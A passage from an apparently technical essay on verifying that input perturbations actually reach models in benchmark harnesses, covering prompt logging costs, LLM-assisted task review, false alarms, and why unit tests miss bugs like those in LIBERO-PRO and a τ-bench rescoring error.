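Storing the prompts for this comparison takes little space on an ordinary text benchmark. A thousand prompts of 500 tokens take up about 2 megabytes at four bytes per token. Agents need more space because they send the whole conversation again at each step. A run with 100 requests of 100,000 tokens each produces 40 megabytes, and a thousand such runs produce 40 gigabytes. For runs this large, the evaluator can keep a hash of every request and the full text of only those that contain the perturbation.

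The larger burden is the time it takes to write `intended` for each perturbation. An evaluator with 68 perturbations might write it only for the few that matter most, and for the others check only that the options, instructions and solved examples stayed the same. Tran did this in his experiments on science questions, where he perturbed the question and kept the answer options byte-for-byte identical.

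Language models can do some of the reviewing. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five models read each task's instructions, reference solution, scoring script and software environment, and look for contradictions. Reviewing 50 tasks cost less than $15. Together, the models found 83.3% of the problems that human experts had identified in those tasks.

Tu and colleagues found a fault like the LIBERO-PRO bug in another benchmark, where the instructions named one data file and the reference solution read a different one. A reviewer like this might well spot a template that reads the old field. But they say that experts still have to judge the findings, and reading code doesn't measure q. Comparing the inputs measures it exactly and with less effort.

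People who see many false alarms tend to switch the check off. Negative controls will set it off every time, so for those the script should instead require that nothing changed. If the template includes a clock, the check would mark all 1,000 items as unexpected, which is annoying but correct, since the two runs differed in more than the typo. If somebody overrides the check, the results file should record it.

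### Would unit tests be enough?

A unit test, which runs one function on its own, can confirm that the typo function turns "take" into "tske". Programmers may object that other checks are unnecessary, because if the function works and the rest of the harness has tests too, the typo should reach the model.

A unit test of the perturbation function would catch only the first of the five planted faults in the table. In LIBERO-PRO, the code that wrote the new instructions worked correctly, and the bug was in the code that read them. Unit tests are still worth having, because they run in seconds and a failure shows the programmer which function to repair.

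Chen found a case where a correct function led to wrong results. τ-bench's scoring function resets the database and runs the reference solution in it to work out the right final state. It returns the right score, so a unit test of that score would pass, but it leaves the reference solution's data in the database. This is harmless in τ-bench's own software, which doesn't read the database again. Chen's harness, however, scored each run a second time after it had ended, so it compared the reference solution with itself. Fixing this lowered the success rate over 4,320 runs from 94.3% to 65.5%.

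Testing the whole harness on, say, twenty fixed questions whenever the code changes would catch the LIBERO-PRO bug and most total no-ops. It wouldn't reveal that 400 questions in a new dataset contain no words to contract, that a new model's tokeniser ignores capitals, or that a user has misspelled an option. Those faults depend on the run, so the evaluator has to check each run's inputs.
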